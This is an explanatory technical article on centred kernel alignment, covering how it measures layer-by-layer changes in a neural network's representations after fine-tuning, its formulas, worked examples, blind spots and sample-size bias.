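# Measuring how fine-tuning changes a model's internal representations with centred kernel alignment

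## What is compared when a model is fine-tuned

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similarly two sets of neural-network activations arrange the same inputs. Scores range from 0 to 1, where 1 means the two arrangements have the same shape. Researchers use CKA to compare separately trained networks, layers within one network, or a model with its own earlier state. This last comparison is made layer by layer and shows where the model's internal geometry has changed and by how much.

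Developers first train a network on a large general dataset (pre-training) and then train it further on a smaller, more specific one (fine-tuning), such as film reviews with sentiment labels or chest X-rays with diagnoses. Training changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one moment. The anchor checkpoint is the one that later checkpoints are compared with, usually the model just before fine-tuning.

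### From inputs to two matrices

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output and transforms it. The numbers that a layer produces for a given input are its activations. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, the layers work by addition. *Tracing Representation Progression* (2024) describes the step from one layer to the next as a residual update with two main parts: self-attention, which moves information between tokens (the word fragments into which the model's software cuts text), and a multi-layer perceptron, which transforms the features of each token. A blog post, *mechanistic interpretability part 4* (2025), writes the step as

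$$x^{(l)} = x^{(l-1)} + \sum_k \text{output}_k^{(l)}(x^{(l-1)}),$$

where $x^{(l)}$ is the vector after layer $l$ and $k$ runs over the layer's components. This running sum is the residual stream. Every component takes the current sum as input and adds its own output to it, so the stream keeps the same width from bottom to top.

To compare two checkpoints, a researcher runs the same fixed set of reference inputs through both. At a chosen layer, each checkpoint produces a matrix with one row per input and one column per feature. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of comparison methods, defines a model's representation at a layer as this matrix. Here $X$ is the anchor's matrix and $Y$ is the fine-tuned model's. Row 12 of $X$ and row 12 of $Y$ come from the same input, so any difference between them comes from the weights.

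A language model produces a separate vector for every token, so researchers must choose what counts as a row. Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021), in *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, kept one row per text, using the special token whose final vector feeds the classifier. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025), a study of small language models trained on artificial grammars, used every token position in the evaluation set as a row and took the columns from the attention and perceptron modules separately instead of from the residual stream. Either choice is legitimate, but each row must represent the same text or token in both matrices. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), a study of robot-control models, reports a CKA of 0.79 between two layers of one model when the rows were properly paired and 0.02 after the rows of one matrix were shuffled.

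The effect of a change in weights depends on the layer's inputs, which a direct comparison of the two sets of weights ignores. If fine-tuning changes a linear layer's weights from $W$ to $W + \Delta W$, its output for inputs $X$ changes by $X\Delta W$. A large $\Delta W$ has no effect if it acts only on directions that the inputs never occupy, and a small one has a large effect if it acts on a direction in which all the inputs are large. Different weights can also compute the same function. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, give the standard example, in which multiplying a layer's activations by any invertible matrix $A$ and the next layer's weights by $A^{-1}$ leaves the output unchanged.

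Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, compared both weights and representations in image networks pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs, and fine-tuned on chest X-rays. The fine-tuned network's weights ended about 237 units from its anchor, a small distance compared with 598 for a network trained on the X-rays from random weights. But CKA between the fine-tuned network and its anchor fell steadily from 0.62 at the first convolution to 0.05 in the last group of layers. The paper describes the two networks as highly similar, which is generous for the first layer and hard to reconcile with the last. The weight distance did not reveal that the late layers now arranged their inputs almost entirely differently.

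One number per layer is appealing mostly for practical reasons. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 features per layer, run on 10,000 inputs, produces about 41 million activations per layer and 1.3 billion per checkpoint. A score per layer reduces the comparison to 32 numbers, which fit on a single curve. However, a drop in the score doesn't show which inputs the model represents differently or what the new features encode.

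### How the score reached neural networks

The idea behind CKA came from psychology and statistics, where there were no neurons to match between systems. In 1970 Shepard and Chipman proposed comparing two systems through the relations among their representations of the same objects, an approach known as second-order isomorphism. In 1976 Robert and Escoufier published the RV coefficient, a kind of correlation between two data matrices whose rows correspond. Neuroscientists adopted the same strategy in 2008 as representational similarity analysis. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), a cross-disciplinary review, describes the method's use for comparing brain regions between humans and other primates, and for comparing recordings of brain activity with artificial networks.

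A neuron in a monkey has no matching unit in a human brain scan, so researchers compare how each system responds to the same set of stimuli. For each system, they tabulate how similar the responses to every pair of stimuli are, then check whether the two tables agree. When the entries are dot products between rows of activations, the table is called a Gram matrix. It has one row and one column per input, so systems with different numbers of neurons give tables of the same size.

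Machine learning researchers first compared networks with canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the weighted combinations of neurons in one network that correlate best with combinations in another. Raghu and colleagues applied a version of it to neural networks in 2017, and Morcos and colleagues applied another in 2018. Kornblith and colleagues objected that plain CCA is insensitive to too many changes. Its score stays the same under every invertible linear transformation of the features, even one that stretches a negligible direction until it dominates. They also proved that any measure with this property gives all full-rank representations the same score once a layer has at least as many features as there are inputs. For a language model with 4,096 features and a few hundred reference inputs, such a measure would show no change, whatever fine-tuning had done.

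Their alternative was CKA, which they took from earlier work on kernel methods. It measures how closely two centred Gram matrices agree. Only rotations, reflections, reorderings of neurons and uniform changes of scale leave the score unchanged. When similarity is measured with dot products, CKA is equivalent to the RV coefficient, which was already four decades old. The 2019 paper added an argument for using CKA on neural networks and a test of it.

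To test similarity measures, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten convolutional networks of identical design on a standard set of small images, each from different random starting weights. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another and counted how often it was at the same depth. It was 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, 45.4% with linear regression and 15.1% with the best CCA variant. The margin was much smaller for transformers, where all the measures passed the test. Passing requires only that the correct layer score higher than the others, so the result doesn't show how much change a fall in CKA from 0.95 to 0.90 represents.

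CKA nevertheless spread quickly. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes it as one of the most widely used metrics for comparing neural representations.

### Independently trained pairs and fine-tuned pairs

The argument for ignoring rotation applies to networks that started from different random weights. Neuron 17 in one has no connection with neuron 17 in the other, and the same computation could be arranged in a different neuron order or spread over different axes. *Unraveling Syntax* gives this as the reason for using linear CKA to compare 30 training runs from different random seeds (435 pairs), where subtracting one run's activations from another's would be almost meaningless.

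A fine-tuned model inherits its anchor's weights and with them its coordinates, and there is decent evidence that the coordinates survive fine-tuning. Neyshabur and colleagues took two networks fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights and mixed their weights in varying proportions, which gave a series of models on the straight line between them. Accuracy held up along the whole line. Mixing weights neuron by neuron should badly damage a network's accuracy if the neurons don't correspond, and accuracy did drop clearly for pairs trained from random weights, even when both networks started from the same random weights. So it seems to matter that pre-training has already organised the starting weights.

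*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that language models fine-tuned from one pre-trained model could end up in a few separate low-loss regions, with barriers of higher loss between them. When the researchers tried to match neurons within attention heads across runs, the best match they found was the original order, so a reordering of neurons probably doesn't explain the separation.

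In theory, the coordinates of the residual stream should be arbitrary, but in trained transformers they are not. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) investigates why, and tentatively attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales each coordinate separately. If individual coordinates are meaningful, that is one more reason to compare each coordinate with itself before and after fine-tuning.

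*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) ran 10,000 samples of ordinary text through a base model and a fine-tuned one, took the difference between their middle-layer activations, and averaged it at each of the first five token positions. It then translated the average differences into words with a tool that maps internal vectors to tokens. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the top words included "stocks", "options" and "investments", though the text was unrelated to finance. Across 33 specially fine-tuned models, an automated investigator that saw such results identified the broad training objective more than twice as well as one that could only chat with the models.

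CKA would largely miss this trace. It subtracts each column's mean before comparing, so a shift that is the same for every input has no effect on the result. Rotations have no effect either. Suppose a layer has two features, and the anchor places input A at (3, 0) and input B at (0, 1). If fine-tuning swaps the features, A moves to (0, 3) and B to (1, 0). The distance between A and B is still √10, and CKA computed over more inputs with the same swap would be exactly 1. But a later layer that depended on the first feature, and whose weights had not changed, would now receive 0 from A instead of 3.

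CKA was built to compare unrelated networks but became a standard tool for comparing related ones. The early papers give fairly brief reasons for using it, none of them specific to comparing a model with its own starting point. Neyshabur and colleagues chose CKA because it was the latest method and gave better results than its predecessors. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, used it as one of several similarity techniques in the literature, comparing each layer of an image network before and after training on a second task. Phang and colleagues noted that CKA is unaffected by rotation and scale, which they considered ideal for neural representations in general.

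A better reason to use CKA is that it can compare different layers. Phang and colleagues compared every layer of a language model with every other layer, within the original model, within the fine-tuned one, between the two, and between two fine-tuning runs. Features in layer 3 need not correspond to features in layer 20, so subtraction would be a poor guide for most of these comparisons, whereas CKA scores them all on the same scale. CKA is also defensible for matching layers, since a rotation that later layers have learned to undo doesn't change what the model computes. But it answers a different question from a direct comparison. CKA measures whether the inputs keep their arrangement relative to one another, while direct drift, the change in the layer's own coordinates, also registers a move of the whole arrangement.

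### What a user wants to know

Most people who compute these scores first ask which layers changed, and CKA tends to show this clearly. In *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026), a study of language models fine-tuned for translation, the early layers remained almost perfectly aligned with the pre-trained model.

It is harder to say how far a layer moved, because the score has no unit. *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026) uses CKA to check how much of a vision-language model's geometry survives training for robot control. It defines a score of 1.0 as the same geometric structure up to rotation and uniform scaling. Lower scores mean that fine-tuning has reshaped the layer, but a score of 0.8 does not mean twice as much change as 0.9 in any sense that applies across models.

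The user needs something to compare the score with. The translation study also compared the models it had fine-tuned for different languages with each other. On the source side, the similarity often stayed above 0.95 even at layer 36, while on the target side it fell below 0.20 in some cases. Neither figure would mean much alone, but together they show that the models diverged on the text they had to produce.

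A CKA score alone can't show whether the change affects the model's behaviour. Klabunde and colleagues warn that similar representations can still produce different outputs, and that different representations can produce similar outputs. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022), for example, revisited the kind of two-task image experiment in which Ramasesh and colleagues had seen CKA fall sharply in the upper layers. Simple linear classifiers trained on the activations showed that the representations were still highly useful for the first task.

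In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) raise a similar doubt for language models of up to 7 billion parameters. The layers whose attention patterns changed most during fine-tuning often did not contain the components that mattered most for the task. But they based this comparison on attention patterns and measured the change in representational geometry separately, so how closely a drop in CKA tracks causal importance remains open.

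## Calculating CKA and knowing what it ignores

Linear CKA, the version most researchers use, compares the anchor's matrix $X$ with the fine-tuned model's matrix $Y$ for one layer, each with $n$ inputs as rows and $p$ features as columns. It centres the columns, forms a Gram matrix from each matrix, measures how similar the two Gram matrices are, and normalises the result.

### The calculation

Centring subtracts each column's mean, so every feature averages zero over the reference inputs. The Gram matrices are then $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$. An entry is large and positive when two inputs shift the features away from their averages in the same direction, and negative when the shifts are in opposite directions.

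The Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) measures the agreement between the two tables. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) gives the simplest description of it: unroll each centred table into one long vector, take the dot product of the two vectors, and divide by $(n-1)^2$. In matrix notation,

$$\text{HSIC}(K,L) = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\text{tr}(KHLH), \qquad H = I_n - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top .$$

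The matrix $H$ centres the Gram matrices. It has no effect if the columns of $X$ and $Y$ already have mean zero, but the general formula needs it because other similarity functions produce a Gram matrix without explicit columns to centre.

Gretton and colleagues introduced HSIC in 2005 as a test of whether two sets of variables are independent. Linear HSIC, which uses dot products as the similarities, is the sum of the squared covariances between every feature of $X$ and every feature of $Y$, so a value of zero rules out only linear relationships. For example, if $X$ is a single feature with the values −1, 0 and 1 on three inputs, and $Y$ is its square, then $X$ completely determines $Y$, but their covariance is zero, so linear CKA is also zero.

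HSIC also depends on the size of the activations. As *REEF* (2024), a paper on fingerprinting language models, works out, multiplying $X$ by $c_1$ and $Y$ by $c_2$ multiplies HSIC by $c_1^2c_2^2$. CKA removes this dependence by dividing by the agreement of each table with itself:

$$\text{CKA}(K,L) = \frac{\text{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\text{HSIC}(K,K)\,\text{HSIC}(L,L)}} .$$

The factors of $(n-1)^2$ cancel, leaving the cosine of the angle between the two centred Gram matrices, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* describes it. This cosine can't be negative, because linear HSIC is a sum of squares. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) adds the condition that neither term in the denominator may be zero. CKA is undefined for a layer that produces the same activations for every input, because there is no arrangement to compare.

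### Four inputs, two features

Suppose the anchor places four inputs at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and fine-tuning stretches the first feature threefold. The columns already average zero, so the Gram matrices are

$$XX^\top=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0&0\\-1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&-1\\0&0&-1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad YY^\top=\begin{pmatrix}9&-9&0&0\\-9&9&0&0\\0&0&1&-1\\0&0&-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying the matching entries of the two tables and adding the products gives 40. The same calculation gives 8 for the first table with itself and 328 for the second with itself. The CKA score is 40/√(8 × 328), or about 0.78.

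Suppose instead that fine-tuning rotates the anchor's points by 90 degrees and doubles their distance from the origin. The input at (1, 0) moves to (0, 2), the one at (0, 1) moves to (−2, 0), and so on. Every entry of the Gram matrix quadruples, so the score is 32/√(8 × 128) = 1. Yet every input has moved by √5, or about 2.24, whereas the stretch moved two inputs by 2 and left the other two in place. The rotation is therefore the larger change by direct drift, but CKA does not detect it.

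The score also responds unevenly in this example. A 10% stretch gives 0.996, a twofold stretch gives 0.86, and the score approaches 0.71 as the stretch grows without limit. Erasing the first feature also gives 0.71, so you can't tell from that score alone whether the feature has come to dominate or has vanished. Small changes barely lower the score because CKA is a cosine, which is nearly flat where its value is close to 1. *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* (2022) instead uses the angle, which it calls Angular CKA. The angle is about 5 degrees for the 10% stretch, about 39 for the threefold stretch and 45 for the unlimited one, so it spreads out scores that are crowded close to 1.

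### Comparing inputs or comparing features

The Gram matrices compare inputs with inputs, but the same score comes from comparing features with features. Kornblith and colleagues base CKA on this identity. Multiplying matching entries of two symmetric matrices and adding the products is the same as taking the trace of their matrix product, and a trace doesn't change when the factors rotate cyclically:

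$$\text{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top) = \text{tr}(Y^\top XX^\top Y) = \|Y^\top X\|_F^2 .$$

The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Applying the identity to all three HSIC terms gives the feature form of linear CKA for centred matrices:

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F} .$$

In the stretched example, $Y^\top X$ has 6 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and 36 + 4 is again 40.

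The shape of the matrices determines which form needs less computation and memory. A Gram matrix takes about $n^2p$ multiplications to compute and has $n^2$ entries, while a feature-by-feature matrix takes about $np^2$ and has $p^2$. For 500 texts and 4,096 features, the Gram matrix has 250,000 entries and the feature matrix has nearly 17 million. The feature matrix is the smaller one when every token is a row, because a million tokens would need a Gram matrix with a trillion entries, while the feature matrix would stay the same size. The feature matrix can also be computed in batches, by adding each batch's products to a running total and correcting for the column means at the end.

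The Gram form is usually better for convolutional image networks, because a layer with 64 channels on a 112-by-112 grid has about 800,000 features. When the number of inputs and the number of features are both large, either form takes a lot of memory. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* addressed this problem in wide, deep networks by averaging HSIC over small batches of inputs instead of holding the whole dataset's activations in memory.

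Which form takes less computation also depends on the number of comparisons. With 10,000 inputs and 4,096 features, the feature form needs fewer multiplications to compare each of 32 layers with the same layer before fine-tuning. But to compare all 32 layers before fine-tuning with all 32 after, the Gram form needs about a seventh as many multiplications as the feature form, because each layer's Gram matrix can be reused in all of that layer's comparisons.

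### Changes that leave the score at 1

Rotating a representation $X$ multiplies it by an orthogonal matrix $Q$, for which $QQ^\top = I$. The Gram matrix becomes $(XQ)(XQ)^\top = XQQ^\top X^\top = XX^\top$, so CKA doesn't change. Reflections and reorderings of the features are also orthogonal, so they don't change it either. Multiplying all activations by $c$ multiplies the Gram matrix by $c^2$, which cancels between the numerator and denominator. Adding a fixed vector to every row shifts the column means by that vector, so centring removes it.

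A lemma in Alvarez (2026), *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space*, explains all these results. The centred linear Gram matrix is identical to the centred table of $-\tfrac12\|x_i - x_j\|^2$, so it depends only on the distances between pairs of inputs. Scaling all the distances by the same factor therefore keeps the score at 1. Conversely, a score of exactly 1 requires proportional Gram matrices, which means that the inputs form the same figure as before, apart from its size, position and orientation. This dependence on distances is also why Williams (2024), in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*, could show that CKA is largely equivalent to representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, once that method includes a centring step.

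*Exploring Representation Invariance in Finetuning* (2025) states this invariance for fine-tuning. Any fine-tuned representation of the form $\alpha XQ$ has a CKA of 1 with the pre-trained $X$, and the paper treats the two as equivalent. That is reasonable if a new classifier will be trained on the layer's output, since its weights can absorb the rotation, but not if the output goes to the model's own next layer and that layer's weights have stayed fixed.

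Centring is easy to forget in code, and omitting it can raise or lower the score. If the original four points are all shifted by (5, 0), CKA between the original and shifted points is 0.03 without centring, instead of 1. If both the anchor's points and the stretched ones have this offset, the uncentred score is 0.93 instead of 0.78, because the shared offset outweighs the difference between them.

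Because CKA ignores shifts, it can miss a change when all the reference inputs belong to one category. In *POUR*, Le, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers to forget a class and computed CKA with the original model separately on the forgotten class and on the other classes. After their method removed the class "airplane", the score was 0.23 on airplanes and 0.95 on the other classes. Centring over airplanes alone subtracts their average representation, so a centred score on airplanes reflects only how they differ from one another. If training had just moved every airplane's representation by the same vector into the middle of the trucks, CKA on airplanes would have stayed at 1. Computing CKA on airplanes and other classes together would reveal the shift.

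### Why CKA doesn't ignore every invertible map

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), the older method, gives the same score after any invertible linear map of the features, including the threefold stretch. Kornblith and colleagues rejected this invariance mainly because of their theorem about layers with more features than the dataset has examples.

Let $X$ and $Y$ be matrices with $n$ rows, $p$ columns and rank $n$, which requires at least as many features as inputs. Let $s$ be any similarity measure that stays the same when an invertible matrix multiplies its first argument. Then $s(X,Z) = s(Y,Z)$ for every $Z$. The proof constructs the map that makes the two equal. Add $p-n$ further rows to $X$ so that it becomes a square invertible matrix $\tilde X$, and do the same for $Y$. The matrix $A = \tilde X^{-1}\tilde Y$ is invertible and satisfies $XA = Y$, so

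$$s(X,Z) = s(XA,Z) = s(Y,Z).$$

If $X$ and $Z$ are both the anchor, every full-rank fine-tuned state $Y$ gets the same score against the anchor as the anchor gets against itself. Kornblith and colleagues point out that some convolutional layers have more neurons than the training set has examples, so comparing two networks would require more data than training them.

Having somewhat more inputs than features doesn't remove the difficulty. For two unrelated random matrices with $p$ features each and $n$ inputs, the average squared canonical correlation is about $p/n$. With 4,096 features and 10,000 inputs, chance alone gives 0.41. Linear CKA doesn't lose all ability to discriminate in this way, but it is also biased when inputs are few. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* that no estimator of CKA can be entirely free of bias.

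A measure cannot ignore both rotations and separate rescalings of each feature without ignoring every invertible linear map, because the singular value decomposition factors any invertible matrix into a rotation, a rescaling of the axes and another rotation (allowing reflections).

Kornblith and colleagues also argue that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, makes progress first along the directions in which the inputs vary most, so stretching a direction changes what a network learns next. Networks trained from different random weights also end up with similar large principal components (the directions of greatest variance), which suggests that scale carries information. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) notes that batch normalisation, which rescales each feature separately, is an invertible linear map yet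 changes the network's behaviour, so it isn't clear that a similarity measure should ignore it.

The theorem is a stronger argument than the others, which are about training and so are less relevant to a user who wants to know whether a finished model still holds the same information in a layer. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that linear CKA can come arbitrarily close to zero for two networks that compute the same function, because the score responds to unequal scaling and to duplicated features. For example, suppose the anchor represents four inputs as (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 0.1) and (0, −0.1). Shrinking the first feature tenfold and enlarging the second tenfold lowers CKA to 0.02, although the next layer could restore the original by multiplying the first by ten and dividing the second by ten. Similarly, nine copies of a feature have the same effect on the Gram matrix as stretching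 that feature threefold, without adding any information.

Milder rescaling has little effect on the score. Le and colleagues show that if the largest and smallest stretch factors differ by a small fraction $\varepsilon$, the score stays within order $\varepsilon$ of 1. The 10% stretch lowered the score by less than half a percentage point, which is well within that bound.

### Large directions count most

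Rewriting CKA in terms of principal components shows exactly how much each direction contributes. For component $i$ of $X$, let $\mathbf{u}_i$ be the unit vector that lists the component's relative value on each input, and let $\lambda_i$ be the corresponding eigenvalue of the Gram matrix, which is proportional to the variance along that component. Let $\mathbf{v}_j$ and $\mu_j$ be the same quantities for component $j$ of $Y$. The formula that Kornblith and colleagues derive is then

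$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \lambda_i \mu_j \,(\mathbf{u}_i^\top \mathbf{v}_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2 \; \sum_j \mu_j^2}} .$$

The numerator sums the squared overlaps between every component of one representation and every component of the other, each weighted by both components' variances. CCA uses the same squared overlaps without weights. In the stretched example the components coincide, so CCA gives 1. The eigenvalues are 2 and 2 for the anchor and 18 and 2 for the stretched version, so the weighted formula again gives 0.78.

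If one direction has ten times the spread of another in both models, it has a hundred times the variance and gets ten thousand times the weight in CKA. For example, a layer might have one component of variance 100 and 99 components of variance 1. If fine-tuning keeps the large component and replaces the other 99 with new ones unrelated to anything in the anchor, about half of the layer's total variance now encodes something else, but CKA is still 10,000/10,099, or 0.99. In real models, a handful of extreme features can have this effect, and a user who wants to know about the remaining directions has to deal with those features first.

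Irrelevant variance can also lower the score. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) analyses the CKA between a representation and a rotated copy of itself with strong random noise added. As the noise grows, CKA falls to at most the order of $\sqrt{k/n}$, where $k$ is the number of dimensions the signal occupies and $n$ is the number of inputs. With ten signal dimensions and 1,000 inputs, that is about 0.1, even though the noisy copy still contains the whole signal.

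Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, give reasons for and against using variance as a measure of importance. They criticise CCA for attaching too much importance to small, noisy directions, which CKA's weights avoid. But they also joined the lower layers of one image network to the upper layers of another through a fitted linear map, restricted to a few directions, and found that the variance along a direction did not correspond directly to the information it held for the task. Weighting by variance therefore guards well against noise but is a less reliable guide to which directions a network uses.

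CCA and linear CKA are the two ends of a single family of similarity measures. Kornblith and colleagues regularise CCA with a penalty $\kappa$, which gives each component the weight $\lambda/(\lambda+\kappa)$. With no penalty, all components count equally, which is CCA. As the penalties on both representations grow without limit, the weights become proportional to variance, and with suitable normalisation the result is linear CKA. If only one penalty grows without limit and the other stays at zero, the result is linear regression, which weights by the variance of one representation and ignores the other's. Kornblith and colleagues consider intermediate settings less useful for exploration because the penalty has to be chosen.

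The same decomposition can show where two representations agree, which can't be seen from the single score. Kornblith and colleagues multiplied each eigenvector of one network's Gram matrix by the other network's Gram matrix and recorded how far it was stretched and turned. Two image classifiers trained from different random weights agreed only on the largest eigenvectors. In the layer before the output they shared about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes in the dataset. In a separate check, the researchers computed CKA within each class and averaged the results. These scores were similar to those for all the images together, so the agreement wasn't only about separating classes.

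### The RBF kernel and its bandwidth

A kernel is the function that fills in the Gram matrix, and the dot product is only one choice. Kornblith and colleagues also tested the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, also called the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(x_i,x_j) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x_i-x_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Identical inputs have a similarity of 1, and similarity falls towards 0 as inputs move apart. *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis* (Williams, 2025) describes dissimilarity as rising with distance and then levelling off, so that all pairs beyond a certain distance count as about equally different. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets that distance.

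Researchers usually set $\sigma$ to a fraction of the median distance between inputs. At a fraction of 0.8, two inputs at the median distance have a similarity of 0.46. At 0.4 it is 0.04, and at 0.2 it is about four in a million, so only close neighbours contribute. RBF CKA with a small bandwidth therefore measures whether inputs keep their nearest neighbours, while linear CKA depends mostly on the large distances.

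This choice of bandwidth also keeps CKA invariant to uniform scaling, provided that each representation uses its own median. If a researcher reused the anchor's $\sigma$ for every later checkpoint, uniform growth in the activations would look like a change in geometry. Rotations and shifts don't affect CKA in either case, because they don't change distances.

RBF CKA needs many inputs when its bandwidth is small. With a fraction of 0.2, it scores the four points and their threefold stretch above 0.9999, because the kernel values between different points are close to zero and both Gram matrices are therefore almost the identity matrix. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found the same weakness on a realistic scale. In its comparison of vision models on ImageNet photographs, linear CKA stabilised with 10,000 images, but RBF CKA at 0.2 needed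 30,000 and still varied slightly more from sample to sample.

Alvarez proves in *Gaussian RBF Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) in the Large-Bandwidth Limit* that RBF CKA converges to linear CKA as the bandwidth $\sigma$ grows, with the gap shrinking in proportion to $1/\sigma^2$. When $\sigma$ is large, the exponential is nearly equal to 1 minus a multiple of the squared distance. Centring removes the 1 and turns the squared distances into the linear Gram matrix, up to a constant factor. On the four points, RBF CKA is 0.84 with $\sigma$ at the median distance and 0.79 at three times the median, compared with 0.78 for linear CKA.

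How soon RBF CKA converges to linear CKA as $\sigma$ grows depends on what Alvarez calls eccentricity, the largest distance between any two inputs divided by the median distance. Once $\sigma$, in units of the median distance, is well above the eccentricity, the two scores should be close. To learn something from RBF CKA that linear CKA doesn't show, a user needs a $\sigma$ below that range, and therefore a larger sample. According to *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures*, the linear kernel is virtually ubiquitous because early experiments found that it did about as well as the alternatives.

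### The 2019 experiments

Those early experiments are mainly the layer-matching test by Kornblith and colleagues, which used ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The test left out the output layer, so each layer had nine candidate matches in another copy, and a random guess would be right about 11% of the time.

RBF CKA matched linear CKA's 99.3% at a bandwidth of 0.8, and scored 99.1% at 0.4 and 80.6% at 0.2. The CCA variant that reached 15.1% was SVCCA, which first discards the components with the least variance. Plain CCA did no better than guessing. Linear HSIC, which is CKA without the normalisation, scored 22.2%, so much of CKA's success depends on removing differences of scale between layers.

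The researchers repeated the test on ten transformers trained to translate English into German, using 75,804 tokens as rows. Here the ranking depended on where in each sublayer they took the activations.

| Measure | Convolutional network | Transformer, attention or feed-forward output | Transformer, after the residual addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 86.0% | 73.6% |
| RBF CKA (0.4) | 99.1% | 89.1% | 98.1% |
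| CCA (mean squared correlation) | 10.6% | 95.3% | 95.2% |
| SVCCA (mean squared correlation) | 15.1% | 90.8% | 84.7% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% | 76.0% | 36.9% |

The last column matters most for language models because many fine-tuning studies use activations from the residual stream. In that column, linear CKA did much worse than both CCA and RBF CKA. This is plausibly because neighbouring layers share most of their large directions, which dominate linear CKA and make the layers hard to tell apart. The 99.3% result comes from an architecture whose successive layers differ much more.

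Other experiments in the paper checked CKA against independent measures. In one, the researchers deepened a convolutional network by repeating its layers up to eight times. The deepest version had 66 layers and was less accurate than the ten-layer original (91.3% against 93.9%). CKA showed that more than half of its layers were very similar to the last one, as if they contributed nothing. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations, and accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network. This is better evidence than layer matching that a high CKA can indicate a real lack of change, although it only compares layers within one network.

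They also found that wider networks learn more similar representations. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a related dataset with a hundred classes, resembled each other in early layers but not in later ones. Untrained networks were much less similar to trained ones.

In the 2019 experiments that compared networks, each network started from its own random weights, and none was compared with a fine-tuned copy of itself. The layer-matching test therefore assessed how well CKA matches layers across random initialisations, not how sensitive it is to fine-tuning. With fine-tuning, the corresponding layer is already known, and the difficulty is measuring a change that may be small. Testing this sensitivity would require pairs of checkpoints that differ by a known amount.

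## Choosing the inputs and how many to use

A CKA score compares two checkpoints only on the reference inputs used to compute it. With too few inputs, the standard score is too high, but a formula predicts this error and it can be corrected fairly well. There is no similar correction for poorly chosen inputs, and the same two checkpoints can score very differently on different texts or images.

### Why few inputs raise the score

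Suppose $X$ and $Y$ are matrices of independent random numbers, each with $n$ inputs and $p$ features. They are unrelated, so their CKA should be close to zero, but both Gram matrices have a large diagonal. A diagonal entry is the dot product of an input with itself, which for standard normal numbers is close to $p$. An off-diagonal entry is the dot product of two unrelated inputs, which is negative as often as positive and is typically about $\sqrt{p}$ in size.

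Multiplying the matching entries of the two tables and adding the products gives about $np^2$, all of it from the diagonal, because the off-diagonal products cancel on average. Multiplying one table by itself in the same way gives $np(p+n+1)$ on average, because squares don't cancel. The score is therefore about

$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{np^2}{np(p+n+1)} = \frac{p}{p+n+1}.$$

Smilde and colleagues published a more general version in 2008 for matrices with different numbers of features, and *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* applies it to CKA. With 290 inputs, two unrelated representations score about 0.73 if each has 768 features and 0.93 if each has 4,096. With 10,000 inputs and 4,096 features, they still score 0.29.

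Unrelated representations from real networks usually score lower than this, because their features are correlated and most of the variance lies in far fewer than $p$ directions. The participation ratio estimates this effective dimension from the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the centred Gram matrix, as $(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$. It equals 50 if the variance is spread evenly over 50 directions, and is close to 1 if a single direction dominates. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, prove that averaging linear CKA over all possible shufflings of one matrix's rows gives exactly

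$$\frac{\sqrt{\text{PR}_X\,\text{PR}_Y}}{n-1},$$

where $\text{PR}_X$ and $\text{PR}_Y$ are the two participation ratios, measured on the same $n$ inputs. This result requires no assumption about the distribution of the activations, and for random matrices it agrees closely with the earlier formula. If both representations have a participation ratio of 50, 290 inputs give a chance score of 0.17, however many features the layer has.

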